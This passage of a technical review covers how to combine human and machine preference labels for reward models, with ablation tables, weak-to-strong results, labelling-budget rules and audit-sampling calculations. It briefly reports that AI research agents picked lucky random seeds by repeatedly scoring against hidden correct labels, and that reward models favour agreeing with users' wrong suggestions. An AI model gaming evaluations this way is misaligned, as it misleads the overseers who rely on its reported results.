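Using both models was clearly better than using the older ones, although people still disagreed with about one in seven of the kept labels. Some of those disagreements may be differences of taste.

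The table also gives some support to the usual recipe. The gold-trained model agreed with people more often than the best stage-one model did, though it probably had far less training data. The test may favour the gold-trained model somewhat if the people in it followed the same protocol as the people who labelled that model's training data. The paper does not give the gold-trained model's benchmark scores, which would have allowed a more direct comparison of gold and silver as training data.

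### What the human labels contributed

The most informative ablation covers all eight rounds of stage one. It compares the full method with a version in which the best reward model and the language models filtered the same pairs without gold examples or other human guidance. The scores are averages over reward-model benchmarks.

| Round | Original labels | Machine filtering only | With human guidance | With human guidance and reversed pairs |
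|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Machine filtering improved the score by 3.2 points over the eight rounds, and filtering with human guidance improved it by 8.0. Not all of the difference comes from better silver labels, because the human-guided training data also included the gold pairs. But the machine-only version seems to have used reward models chosen with the help of gold labels. If so, the comparison understates the value of human labels.

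The team ran most of its other ablations on the first round only, because repeating the whole pipeline would have taken too long. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points over the seed model, which could be due to chance, while filtering them with human labels raised it by 2.3 points.

Adding retrieved gold examples to the language models' prompts appears to have gained 0.9 points over plain machine labelling. That is a little under half of the gain from human labelling, at far lower cost per pair. But the paper also says that its chart shows changes between consecutive settings, in which case the 0.9 points would come on top of the gain from human labels.

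Machine labels may have done so badly at first because the labelling models were weak. Two of the early ones, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 70.4 and 70.8 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the seed reward model. Their labels could therefore add little to what it had already learned, although a vote among several models would be somewhat better than any one of them.

The team later added much stronger models and tested a vote among all the models it had used. The vote averaged 86.0, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. The vote was better on questions with a correct answer. On JudgeBench, for example, it scored 87.8 against the reward model's 80.0. The reward model was slightly better on most of the benchmarks of subjective preference.

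A pipeline that used only the stronger models from the start might therefore need much less human guidance. The team lacked the resources to try this at scale and left it for future work. Its experiments are good evidence that human labels were valuable with the language models of 2024 and early 2025, but the benefit could be considerably smaller with those of late 2026.

### The same annotators under three protocols

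Human labels were not always much better than machine labels. In another experiment on the first round, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score | Gain over the seed model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with the description and guideline for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
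| The full protocol, with search and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Human judgement without guidelines or tools gained only 0.4 points, not much more than the 0.1 from machine filtering. The full protocol gained eight times as much as this unaided human judgement. A person reading two plausible answers about an unfamiliar subject may be no better than a language model at telling which is true, but can do much better after looking up the facts.

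The smaller differences are uncertain. Before the experiment, the team trained a reward model on each of the three sets and found that the models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points, nearly as much as the 0.7-point difference between labelling with and without the guidelines. This variation between sets is too small to explain the 3.2-point gain, though practice might have contributed to the gain, since the same people labelled all three sets.

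The team also measured how often other labelling methods reproduced the gold labels. On objective pairs, language models alone matched 75% of them, and people without language models matched 81%. Language models with human guidance and retrieved gold examples matched 93%. On subjective pairs, the three methods matched 63%, 76% and 84%, respectively.

These figures don't show that guided machines are more accurate than people. The annotators who made the gold labels had used language models, so the comparison favours methods that also use them. The retrieved examples also came from the gold set, and a close match could reveal the answer.

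The protocol experiment is probably the most useful part of the paper for a developer with a small budget for gold data. Paying for searches and careful guidelines reduces the number of pairs that people can label, but in this case it made their labels far more valuable. The result also means that "human-labelled" is a poor description of a dataset's quality unless readers also know what the annotators were asked to do and what tools they had.

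### Reversing the rejected pairs

Most filters discard pairs with suspicious labels. Liu and colleagues also tried training on the discarded pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. In the eight-round experiment with human guidance, this raised the final score from 79.0 to 83.0. An experimental version of the released model, trained on the 26 million curated pairs plus reversed pairs from the other 14 million, averaged 88.6, up from 85.8.

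Reversal works only if the filter is usually right. People agreed with 92% of the reversals made by the two-model filter, but only 60% of those made by the older Skywork models. If the other reversals are random errors, Angluin and Laird's factor of (1 − 2e)² makes a reversed pair worth about 71% of a clean one with the two-model filter and 4% with the older models.

In the version without human guidance, adding reversed pairs lowered the score in six of the eight rounds, though the final score was slightly higher with them (74.5) than without (74.2). The gain from recycling therefore depends on having a filter that matches human judgments.

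A filter may also reject a pair because both answers are equally good, so neither should be ranked above the other. The team did not investigate the discarded pool thoroughly and warns that it may include noisy preferences or ones that few people share. Higher benchmark scores wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem, because benchmark pairs usually have a clear winner.

### Tests by other researchers

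All the results so far come from the developers, but at least one outside comparison appears to confirm the high scores. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that a Skywork reward model averaged 90.3 on three benchmarks. The model is probably the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, because its safety score on RewardBench 2, the harder successor to RewardBench, is identical to the one Skywork published. Skywork's figures for that version average 91.1 on what seem to be the same three benchmarks. The model had the highest average in the comparison but scored only 64.1 on following precise instructions, 17.8 points below a method in which a language model judges answers by learned criteria.

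The model also ranked highly in 2026. It led RewardBench 2 when *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested it for biases. In June, *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) listed it as the best of the reward models that give a single score, with an average of 85.6 on three benchmarks. In September, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) still put the Skywork series at the top of its RM-Bench table. The last two papers repeat the developers' own figures, so they don't independently confirm the results.

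The tests by Fein and colleagues are more informative about systematic errors. The researchers gave five reward models, including three from the Skywork series, grade-school maths problems with a wrong answer of about 180 words and a correct one of either 170 or 480 words. A model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often at both lengths. Several newer models, including Skywork's Llama version, did worse when the correct answer was long. Their developers had tried to remove the usual preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

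All five models also undervalued answers that expressed uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. A language model trained with such a reward could learn to sound confident even when it should not.

The reward models also agreed with the user too often. Fein and colleagues took questions that a model could judge correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. Skywork's Llama version then agreed with the suggestion 31% of the time, compared with 58% for a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI with the same base model. The Allen Institute model also agreed more often when the user was right (99.6% compared with 89.3%), so part of the difference is that it agrees more often in general.

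These results show that filtering tens of millions of pairs, even with human guidance, can leave biases that reinforcement learning could exploit. Silver labels may not have caused the biases, since reward models trained on other data had similar faults. The base model also matters, because the Skywork models share a training pipeline, yet their rates of agreement with wrong suggestions ranged from 24% to 43%.

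Some of these biases are fairly easy to reduce after training. Fein and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on pairs of answers that differed only in length or in how confident they sounded, then removed the direction in that activity that separated them. This reduced both biases, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point. The same approach failed for the bias towards agreeing with users, because it also reduced agreement with correct suggestions.

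The models also do less well on material unlike ordinary chat. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on ranking long research reports written by AI systems. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama version averaged 61.6, slightly behind a 70-billion-parameter reward model at 63.8. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, came first with 78.9. The benchmark may favour such judges, because language models, including another version of Gemini, scored the reports before people checked the rankings. Still, the 17-point gap suggests that even 26 million curated pairs didn't prepare Skywork's model well for long research reports, which were probably rare among them.

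## Dividing a fixed labelling budget between weak and high-quality labels

With $10,000, a developer could buy 10,000 good labels at a dollar each, 100,000 weak ones at ten cents each, or a mix. In research on this choice, weak labels usually come from a small language model, and good ones are the benchmark's own labels, which experimenters treat as correct. Ashok and May's exchange rate between human and synthetic examples describes the trade-off for one combination of quantities. To divide a budget, a developer also needs to know how the rate changes as the number of labels grows, starting with how well a model can perform when trained on weak labels alone.

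### Students that beat their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. They fine-tuned the small model, the teacher, on correct labels and had it label new examples. A larger model, the student, then learned from the teacher's labels. A third model, as large as the student but trained on correct labels, showed the best result they could expect. Their measure of success was

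performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling model, or 50%.

On 22 language classification tasks, the students nearly always beat their teachers. They typically recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered over 50%. On the preference data OpenAI had used for ChatGPT's reward models, the students recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. In the example above, recovering 10% would mean 62% accuracy instead of 70%. Burns and colleagues could not explain why the students recovered so much less on the preference data.

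Different methods helped on the language tasks and with the reward models. On the language tasks, the best results came from rewarding the student for trusting its own confident predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward models, first fine-tuning the student to reproduce all the answers in the preference data, regardless of which ones people had preferred, added 10 to 20 percentage points.

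Two of the experiments show what correct labels can add to weak ones. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as it began to copy the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy on correct labels peaked recovered about 5 more points of the gap for reward models. Burns and colleagues call this cheating because their setting assumes no correct labels are available. But a developer with a small gold set can do it legitimately, and Skywork did something similar by keeping the version of each reward model that was most accurate on gold pairs.

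The other experiment used correct labels to train only a linear classifier on the student's internal activations. The classifier's accuracy was 72% when the student had not been fine-tuned and 78% when it had first been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole student on correct labels gave 82%. The weak labels therefore made the correct ones more useful, which is the reason for buying both kinds.

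### Newer results for reward models

Later work has recovered much more of the gap on preference data. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem in parallel for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

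*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes this experiment in more detail. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could have predictions scored against them as often as they liked, and some used the scores to pick lucky random seeds. Correct labels therefore guided the choice of method even though no student trained on them. The best method also worked on mathematics and code after some tuning. Another method estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of example, much as CleanRM does, and recovered 78% in the experiment. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training infrastructure, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

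Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, so $18,000 would buy about 14,000 pairs, more than HelpSteer2 contains. Searching for a better way to use weak labels is a good investment if the resulting method works on many datasets, but it is less clearly worthwhile if each dataset needs its own search.

A high recovery rate can also be misleading. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, then tested them on preference datasets from the original source and from others. One student beat its teacher by only 1.2 points but recovered 1,538% of the gap, because the gap was less than a tenth of a point. On a different dataset, the same student did slightly worse than its teacher.

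The students' performance on unfamiliar datasets was hard to predict. A Llama student trained on weak labels for UltraFeedback beat its teacher by 5.8 points on HelpSteer3 but by only 0.6 on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. On average, students with ordinary training were 6.4 points below the ceiling on unfamiliar datasets. The weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those points, so gold labels from the same source would have left most of the shortfall. A developer with money for a few thousand gold labels should therefore spend it on labelling the kinds of prompts and answers that the reward model will judge.

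### Three budget regimes

Burns and colleagues trained their student models only on weak labels. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024), from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, fixes the labelling budget and varies the mix of weak and high-quality labels. The experiments used yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is right. Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model, made the weak labels, and Llama 3 8B learned from them. A high-quality label cost one unit and a weak label cost a tenth of a unit.

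Llama learned first from the weak labels, then from high-quality labels on different examples. Each stage stopped when validation accuracy no longer improved, and the validation labels counted towards the budget.

The best mix depended on the budget in three ways:

- With a small budget, it was best to buy only weak labels. The developer can't afford enough good labels to teach the task, and each extra weak label still helps.
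- With a medium budget, a mixture was best. Weak labels have taught the model nearly all they can, but there isn't enough money to learn the whole task from good ones.
- With a large budget, it was best to buy only good labels, because there were enough of them to train the model fully.

Mallen and Belrose call these the quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant regimes. The table gives their results, averaged over three tasks. I calculated the last three columns from the weak share, assuming the developer spends the whole budget.

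| Budget (units) | Best weak share of labels | Accuracy | Weak labels | Good labels | Share of money spent on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1.0 | 70% | 650 | 0 | 100% |
| 257 | 0.9 | 77% | about 1,220 | about 135 | 47% |
| 1,025 | 0.3 | 82% | about 420 | about 980 | 4% |
| 4,097 | 0 | 87% | 0 | 4,097 | 0% |

A share of labels is very different from a share of money. At a budget of 257, nine labels in ten are weak. Ten labels then cost 9 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.9 units, so the budget buys about 1,350 of them. The 1,220 weak ones cost 122 units and the 135 good ones cost 135, which is close to an even split. In general, if s is the weak share of labels and p is the price of a weak label relative to a good one, the share of money spent on weak labels is

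sp / (sp + 1 − s).

The 0.9 is rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95. The share of money spent on weak labels would then be between 36% and 66%, so "about half" is as precise as the result allows. At 1,025 units, weak labels make up 30% of the labels but only 4% of the spending, which is almost the same as buying only high-quality labels.

Weak labels helped a lot when the budget was small. Replacing about half of 257 good labels with cheap weak ones gained at least 14 points. This minimum comes from a separate comparison in which a weak label cost half a unit and the best mix at a budget of 257 reached only 63%. Buying only good labels was one of the options there, so 257 good labels could have reached at most 63%. At 1,025 units, good labels alone reached 80%, and adding weak ones gained only two points, about the size of the error bars.

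The budgets leave out the cost of training the weak labeller. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned Qwen on 8,000 correct labels, which at one unit each would cost about twice their largest budget. Omitting this cost is reasonable in a simulation, where Qwen stands in for any cheap and unreliable labeller. But a developer who had to train a labeller this way would do better to train Llama directly on the 8,000 labels. The results apply most directly when the weak labeller already exists, as with a general-purpose model that needs only a prompt.

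### What changes the best mix

Better weak labels reduce the need for high-quality ones. When Qwen-1.5 4B replaced the 0.5B version as the labeller, training on weak labels alone worked better, and the advantage of mixing weak and high-quality labels shrank.

Cheaper weak labels raised accuracy only at the smallest budgets. Mallen and Belrose also tried Burns and colleagues' extra reward for confident predictions. With this reward, cutting the price of a weak label from 0.1 to 0.01 units raised accuracy from 59% to 69% at a budget of 17, but accuracy stayed at 76% at a budget of 257 and at 82% at 1,025. At those larger budgets, the student had already learned most of what it could from the weak labels. The remaining error came from the teacher, and more data did not reduce this kind of error in Lu and Smith's analysis.

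A developer can often control the price of machine labels by choosing how much checking to include. In Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic helpfulness data, a judge model voted 32 times on each pair. Each pair cost about one cent, and the votes accounted for almost 99% of that. With a single vote, a pair would cost about a twentieth as much. The judge's votes matched the final majority 92% of the time, so most of the repeated votes changed nothing. But if extra weak labels no longer help, it makes more sense to spend the money on making each one better.

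Larger student models need fewer labels of either kind. Mallen and Belrose tested this on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with weak labels that were 70% accurate. Even 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama 3 8B, but 256 were enough to bring out most of the knowledge in Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten good labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so weak labels were not worth buying at any budget. GPT-4o-mini had already been trained extensively as an assistant, perhaps on questions like these, so its size may not explain this result.

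With current models, the range of budgets at which a mixture is best has probably fallen to a few dozen good labels for familiar tasks. The range may still be much higher for tasks a model doesn't already know well, such as applying a company's own rules. Mallen and Belrose studied how to bring out knowledge a model already has, so their results may not apply where the labels have to teach something new.

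How the developer uses the labels also matters. Putting two labelled examples in each prompt during fine-tuning raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at a budget of 65, and by two points or less at larger budgets. Weak labels did no harm in these examples, but the quality of the training labels mattered a great deal. Buying good labels only for the examples the model was least certain about after the first stage of training gave 79% accuracy at a budget of 257, compared with 77% for examples chosen at random. That difference is within the error bars, and annotators have to wait for the first stage to finish. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) also uses uncertainty to choose which examples get good labels, in order to keep the number of labelling errors in a dataset below a chosen limit.

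### Preference data and open-ended answers

Mallen and Belrose tested only tasks with two possible answers, and their benchmarks are too noisy to show what it takes to get above 99% accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues, in the newest study on fixed budgets, instead tested how well models write answers. Mixing human and synthetic preference data did not help. For Llama 3.1 8B on summarisation, every mixture won between 52% and 56% of comparisons, while the best human set won 59% and the best synthetic set won 72%.

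The order of training may explain why the two studies' results differ. Banerjee and colleagues combined both kinds of data in a single run, whereas Mallen and Belrose put the good labels last to correct what the model had learned from the weak ones. The budget may also matter, since Banerjee and colleagues tried mixtures only at $13,000, and Mallen and Belrose also found mixing unhelpful at large budgets. Neither group tested the other's design, so a developer fine-tuning a chatbot would have to try both.

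In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, the source of the human data mattered too. Models trained on SHP, which is based on Reddit votes, performed worse than before training in all three model families. Models trained on HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed written guidelines, improved steadily as the budget grew. Those trained on HH-RLHF fell in between, even though the test prompts came from the same collection. Reddit votes favour jokes and early comments as well as helpful ones, and Reddit comments don't read like an assistant's answers. Restricting SHP to relevant topics and filtering it by score did not close the gap.

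There is even less evidence on how to divide a budget for reward models. Burns and colleagues measured only accuracy, and Le and colleagues only used their reward models to pick the best of four answers. Nobody in these studies varied the mix of weak and good preference labels and trained a language model against each resulting reward model.

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a related theoretical paper, divides a budget between having people give the correct label and having them choose the better of two machine outputs. The method learns the split from the data, and Dong, Hou and colleagues prove that its estimates become as precise as possible as the data grows. However, it estimates population statistics, such as an average, and does not train a model.

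### Using a pilot to choose the amounts

The best mix depends on the task, the labeller and the student, so a developer can't simply copy the shares in Mallen and Belrose's table. The developer can estimate the right shares with a small pilot. This involves buying a modest number of each kind of label, training the model on subsets of different sizes, and plotting a learning curve of accuracy against the number of labels for each kind.

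Suppose weak labels cost 10 cents each and high-quality labels cost $1. A developer spends $400 on 2,000 weak labels and 200 high-quality ones, then trains a model on each combination of 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 weak labels with 0, 50, 100 or 200 high-quality ones. That makes 16 combinations, or 48 training runs if the developer trains on each three times to average out chance. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a graphics card that rents for $1.75 an hour. At that rate, all 48 runs would cost less than $10.

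The test set may cost more than the rest of the pilot because it also needs high-quality labels. With 400 test questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of two percentage points, and halving that error takes 1,600 questions. Testing every model on the same questions makes comparisons between them more precise, but a pilot with 100 test questions could still easily lead to the wrong mix of weak and high-quality labels.

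If accuracy rises by A points each time the number of weak labels doubles, and by B points each time the number of good labels doubles, there is a simple rule for dividing the money:

share of money for weak labels = A / (A + B).

If each doubling of weak labels adds A points of accuracy and each doubling of good labels adds B, the best split spends money on weak and good labels in the ratio A to B. An extra dollar increases the number of labels of either kind by a fraction inversely proportional to the money already spent on that kind. The accuracy gained is therefore proportional to A divided by spending on weak labels, or B divided by spending on good ones, and the best split makes these gains equal. For example, if A is one point and B is three, a quarter of the money should go to weak labels. Prices affect how many labels the money buys but not how to divide it.

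The rule works only for sizes close to those in the pilot. As the budget grows, A falls towards zero because the student has learned what it can from the weak labels, so more of the money should go to good labels. The formula also always splits the budget between both kinds, although spending it all on one kind was best at both ends of Mallen and Belrose's range. The developer therefore also has to test weak labels alone and good labels alone.

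Extrapolating far beyond the pilot is risky. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, 17 good labels gave 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, and 257 gave at most 63%. That trend would predict at most 70% with 1,025 good labels, but the actual figure was 80%. A developer who relied on the small pilot would have bought too few good labels. Banerjee and colleagues' summarisation results for Qwen 2.5 7B are even more misleading, because the model got worse before it got better. It won 28% of comparisons at $1,000, still well below where it had started, and 52% at $13,000.

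Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, examined learning curves for 24 methods on 265 datasets. About 14% of the curves either got significantly worse at some point as data was added or improved faster after a slow start. The methods were mostly older ones applied to tabular data, so the percentage may not apply to language models, but it was 28% for simple neural networks.

Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, deal with this uncertainty by fitting many curves instead of one. They train the model on growing subsets of the data it already has, resample the results at random, and fit a curve to each resample. Each curve gives an estimate of how many examples the model needs to reach a target. The developer then chooses the total number of examples, q, that minimises

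c(q − q₀) + P × (probability that the model needs more than q),

where q₀ is the number already collected, c is the price of one example and P is the cost of missing the target. The solution is to accept a certain risk of falling short, which is lower when P is high. Suppose half of the curves reach the target by 8,000 examples and 90% of them by 12,000. A developer willing to take a 10% risk would collect 12,000. On several classification, segmentation and detection tasks, this roughly halved the chance of missing the target compared with extrapolating from a single curve.

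Mahmood and colleagues extend the method to several sources of data with different prices, and to collecting data in rounds, fitting new curves after each round. Buying in rounds suits a mixture of weak and good labels particularly well. The developer can start with weak labels, switch to good ones when another batch of weak labels would bring less gain than spending the same money on good ones, and correct an early mistake before most of the budget is gone.

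## How many machine labels to check, and which ones

A developer who has bought 100,000 silver labels needs to know how many are wrong before training on them or buying more. Having people check every label would defeat the purpose of buying silver labels. Checking a random sample costs far less, and the right sample size depends on what the developer wants to learn.

### Estimating the error rate

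The textbook formula for the number of checks is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²,

where p is the expected error rate, m is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If the developer expects about 5% of the labels to be wrong and wants to know the rate to within one percentage point, the formula gives about 1,825 checks. A margin of two points takes only 456. At the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues estimate for a human-labelled preference pair, the larger audit would cost about $2,400 and the smaller one about $600.

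The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the corpus. Adjusting for corpus size lowers it from 1,825 to about 1,790 for 100,000 labels and leaves it at 1,825 for ten million. Checking a fixed percentage of labels is therefore a poor rule. A 1% rate means 1,000 checks for 100,000 labels, but only ten for 1,000 labels and 100,000 for ten million.

A corpus can contain wrong labels even if a random sample of it has none. If the error rate is p, the chance that n random labels are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 100 checks that find no errors, like Zhu and Kang's checks of their GPT-5 judge, still allow an error rate of about 3%, or 3,000 wrong labels in this corpus. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors.

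The textbook formula relies on a normal approximation that works badly when errors are rare. If 100 checks find no errors, the approximation gives an interval from 0% to 0%. If they find two, it gives −0.7% to 4.7%, while an exact calculation gives 0.2% to 7.0%. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend exact intervals for this reason. Exact intervals are slightly wider than necessary, so using them leads to more checks than needed. They can also account for each label being checked only once, which matters when the sample is a large part of a small batch. The few annotation projects that Klie and colleagues found reporting an error rate gave a single figure with no interval, and those that had checked only a sample did not justify its size.

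### Accepting or rejecting the corpus

Often the developer only needs to know whether the corpus is good enough. Acceptance sampling, which the US military originally used to inspect deliveries, answers that question with fewer checks. The developer first makes four choices, for example:

- an acceptable error rate of 2%
- an unacceptable error rate of 5%
- at most a 5% risk of rejecting a corpus with 2% errors (the producer's risk)
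- at most a 10% risk of accepting a corpus with 5% errors (the consumer's risk)

Klie and colleagues describe a simple search for the smallest plan that meets these conditions. The developer starts by permitting no errors in the sample, then works out the largest sample that keeps the producer's risk low enough and the smallest that keeps the consumer's risk low enough. If no sample size satisfies both, the developer permits one more error and tries again.

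| Errors permitted | Most checks the producer's risk allows | Fewest checks the consumer's risk allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 45 |
| 1 | 18 | 77 |
| 9 | 273 | 282 |
| 10 | 310 | 306 |

Ten is the first number that works. The developer checks 306 random labels and accepts the corpus if at most ten are wrong.

An accepted corpus can still have an error rate above 2%. A corpus with 3.5% errors passes about half the time, and one with 4% passes about a third of the time. If those error rates are too high for the intended use, the developer should set the unacceptable rate lower and check a larger sample.

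The developer can save more checks by rejecting the corpus at the eleventh error, which turns up after about 55 checks if 20% of the labels are wrong. In sequential sampling, which extends this idea, the developer decides after every check whether to accept the corpus, reject it or continue. Klie and colleagues simulated this method on two public datasets with known errors, using the same acceptable and unacceptable rates as above.

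| Dataset | True error rate | Single sample | Sequential sampling, average | Estimating the rate to within two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.0% | 305 | 155 | 260 to 501 |
| CoNLL 2003 (names in news text) | 6.4% | 278 | 98 | 288 to 443 |

The paper puts the saving at up to 50% compared with estimating the error rate. It lists a consumer's risk of 20% for these plans, but the sample sizes match a risk of 10%. Sequential sampling saves least when the true error rate lies between the acceptable and unacceptable rates, because it then takes more samples to reach a decision.

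All of these calculations assume that errors are independent. If a model misreads a document, it may mislabel every name in it, so the developer learns much less from checking 20 names from one document than 20 from different documents. Klie and colleagues therefore treat at least a whole sentence as the unit when the labels mark names.

### Small categories need their own samples

Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 labels concern medical questions and 30% of those are wrong. These errors add only 0.6 points to the overall error rate. The 306-check plan would include about six medical labels, and even the audit of 1,825 would include only about 37, which would give their error rate only to within 15 points. A corpus could easily pass either audit with a medical section that is unfit for use.

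The developer needs a separate sample of the medical labels. Measuring a 5% error rate to within two percentage points would mean checking about 370 of the 2,000 medical labels, nearly as many as for the whole corpus. Checking 20 categories of 5,000 labels each this precisely would take about 8,400 checks, so most developers will have to choose the categories where mistakes are most likely or would do the most harm.

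If an audit samples some categories more heavily than others, the developer has to weight the results. Suppose medical labels make up 2% of the corpus, and the developer finds errors in 30% of 372 medical labels and 4% of 456 others. The raw average is almost 16%, but weighting each category's error rate by its share of the corpus gives 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 4% = 4.5%.

A small sample can reveal little about each category. In an audit of SynthAVE, the e-commerce dataset from Scarinci and colleagues, a reviewer checked 100 labels in each of four languages and overturned 5% in Italian and 1% in French. With so few checks, the difference could be chance, and the team estimates that distinguishing the languages would take at least 1,000 checks in each.

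### Random checks measure and targeted checks repair

When most labels are right, checking them at random finds few errors per hour, so targeted checking has people review the labels most likely to be wrong. In SynthAVE, a panel of 21 model judges voted on all 12,726 labels, each of which records whether a product's text supports a stated attribute, such as its colour. An expert then reviewed the 1,416 labels that the majority vote contradicted.

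About 67% of those labels were wrong, so the expert corrected roughly 950. The same number of random checks would have found about 135 errors. But the 67% can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset, which was about 9.5% before the review. For the same reason, Klie and colleagues warn against using automatic error detection to estimate quality.

To estimate how many errors remained, Scarinci and colleagues drew a random sample from the labels that matched the majority vote, with 100 labels on which all the judges had agreed and 300 on which some had dissented. The reviewer overturned none of the unanimous labels and 12 of the others (4%). Unanimous labels were 40.8% of this group, and the group was 88.9% of the dataset, so the estimated error rate after the review is

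0.889 × (0.408 × 0% + 0.592 × 4%) = 2.1%.

Scarinci and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.0% to 3.3%, which is too narrow because it treats the unanimous labels as perfect. Finding no errors in a hundred of those labels is still consistent with a 3% error rate among them. That rate would raise the overall estimate to 3.2%, even before allowing for sampling error in the contradicted labels. The calculation also assumes that the expert made no mistakes on the contradicted labels.

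In a corpus of 100,000 labels with the same proportions, about 11,100 targeted checks would remove roughly 7,400 of the 9,500 errors. The developer would still need a few hundred random checks of the other labels to estimate how many errors remained.

### Targeting human preference labels

Targeted checking needs a good way to find suspicious labels. Skywork used its reward model's errors, and Lu and Smith used inconsistent answers. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to decide which preference pairs people should label.

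GPT-4o first labels every pair of answers. A reward model trains on these labels and scores the same pairs. If it scores GPT-4o's preferred answer much higher than the other, the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. If the scores are close or reversed, the label is suspicious. The method automatically flips the labels with the strongest reversals and sends the next most suspicious ones to people. The cycle then repeats with a new reward model, trained on the human labels, each repeated several times, and the machine labels that fit best.

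Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They ran the cycle on a quarter of each dataset and had the final reward model label the rest. People labelled 6% of all pairs in HH-RLHF and 7% in TL;DR, or about a quarter of the pairs used in the cycle. The table shows how often a language model trained with DPO on the resulting labels beat the model it started from, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

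| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

By this measure, replacing more than nine-tenths of the human labels gave slightly better results than full human labelling. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to leaving out noisy labels, which is plausible given how many mistakes Yeh and colleagues found in HH-RLHF.

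How RLTHF used the human labels was as important as the labels themselves. The full method repeated the human labels and left out doubtful machine ones, and after five rounds it predicted human preferences on HH-RLHF with 87.7% accuracy. When Xu and colleagues dropped both steps, accuracy was 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels (75.7%). A few thousand corrections can easily have no effect if far more machine labels contradict them.

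These results may not carry over to a new dataset. The final reward model reached 91.8% accuracy on HH-RLHF, compared with 72% for the model that Yeh and colleagues trained on the original labels, so the two experiments probably used different versions of the data or the test. Like SelectiveRM, RLTHF could miss a systematic error, because the reward model learns the error and the affected labels then look trustworthy. Xu and colleagues do have people check a sample of the most trusted labels, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. For 100,000 labels, that is fewer than 100 checks, too few to rule out an error rate of 3%.

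### Correcting an average without correcting the labels

Some projects need an average and not individual labels. Dunivin, for instance, wanted to know how many papers had used a given model. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines a large silver set with a small random gold sample to estimate such an average:

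estimate = silver average + average of (gold − silver) on the checked labels

The second term measures the machine's average error and removes it. Suppose the 100,000 labels say whether a conversation contains harmful advice, and the machine marks 12.0% of them as harmful. People check a random 1,000 and find that 100 are harmful. The machine had marked 117 of the same 1,000 as harmful, because it missed 10 harmful conversations and wrongly marked 27 harmless ones. The correction is (100 − 117)/1,000 = −1.7 points, so the estimate is 10.3%.

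The margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (gold − silver)/n + variance of silver/N),

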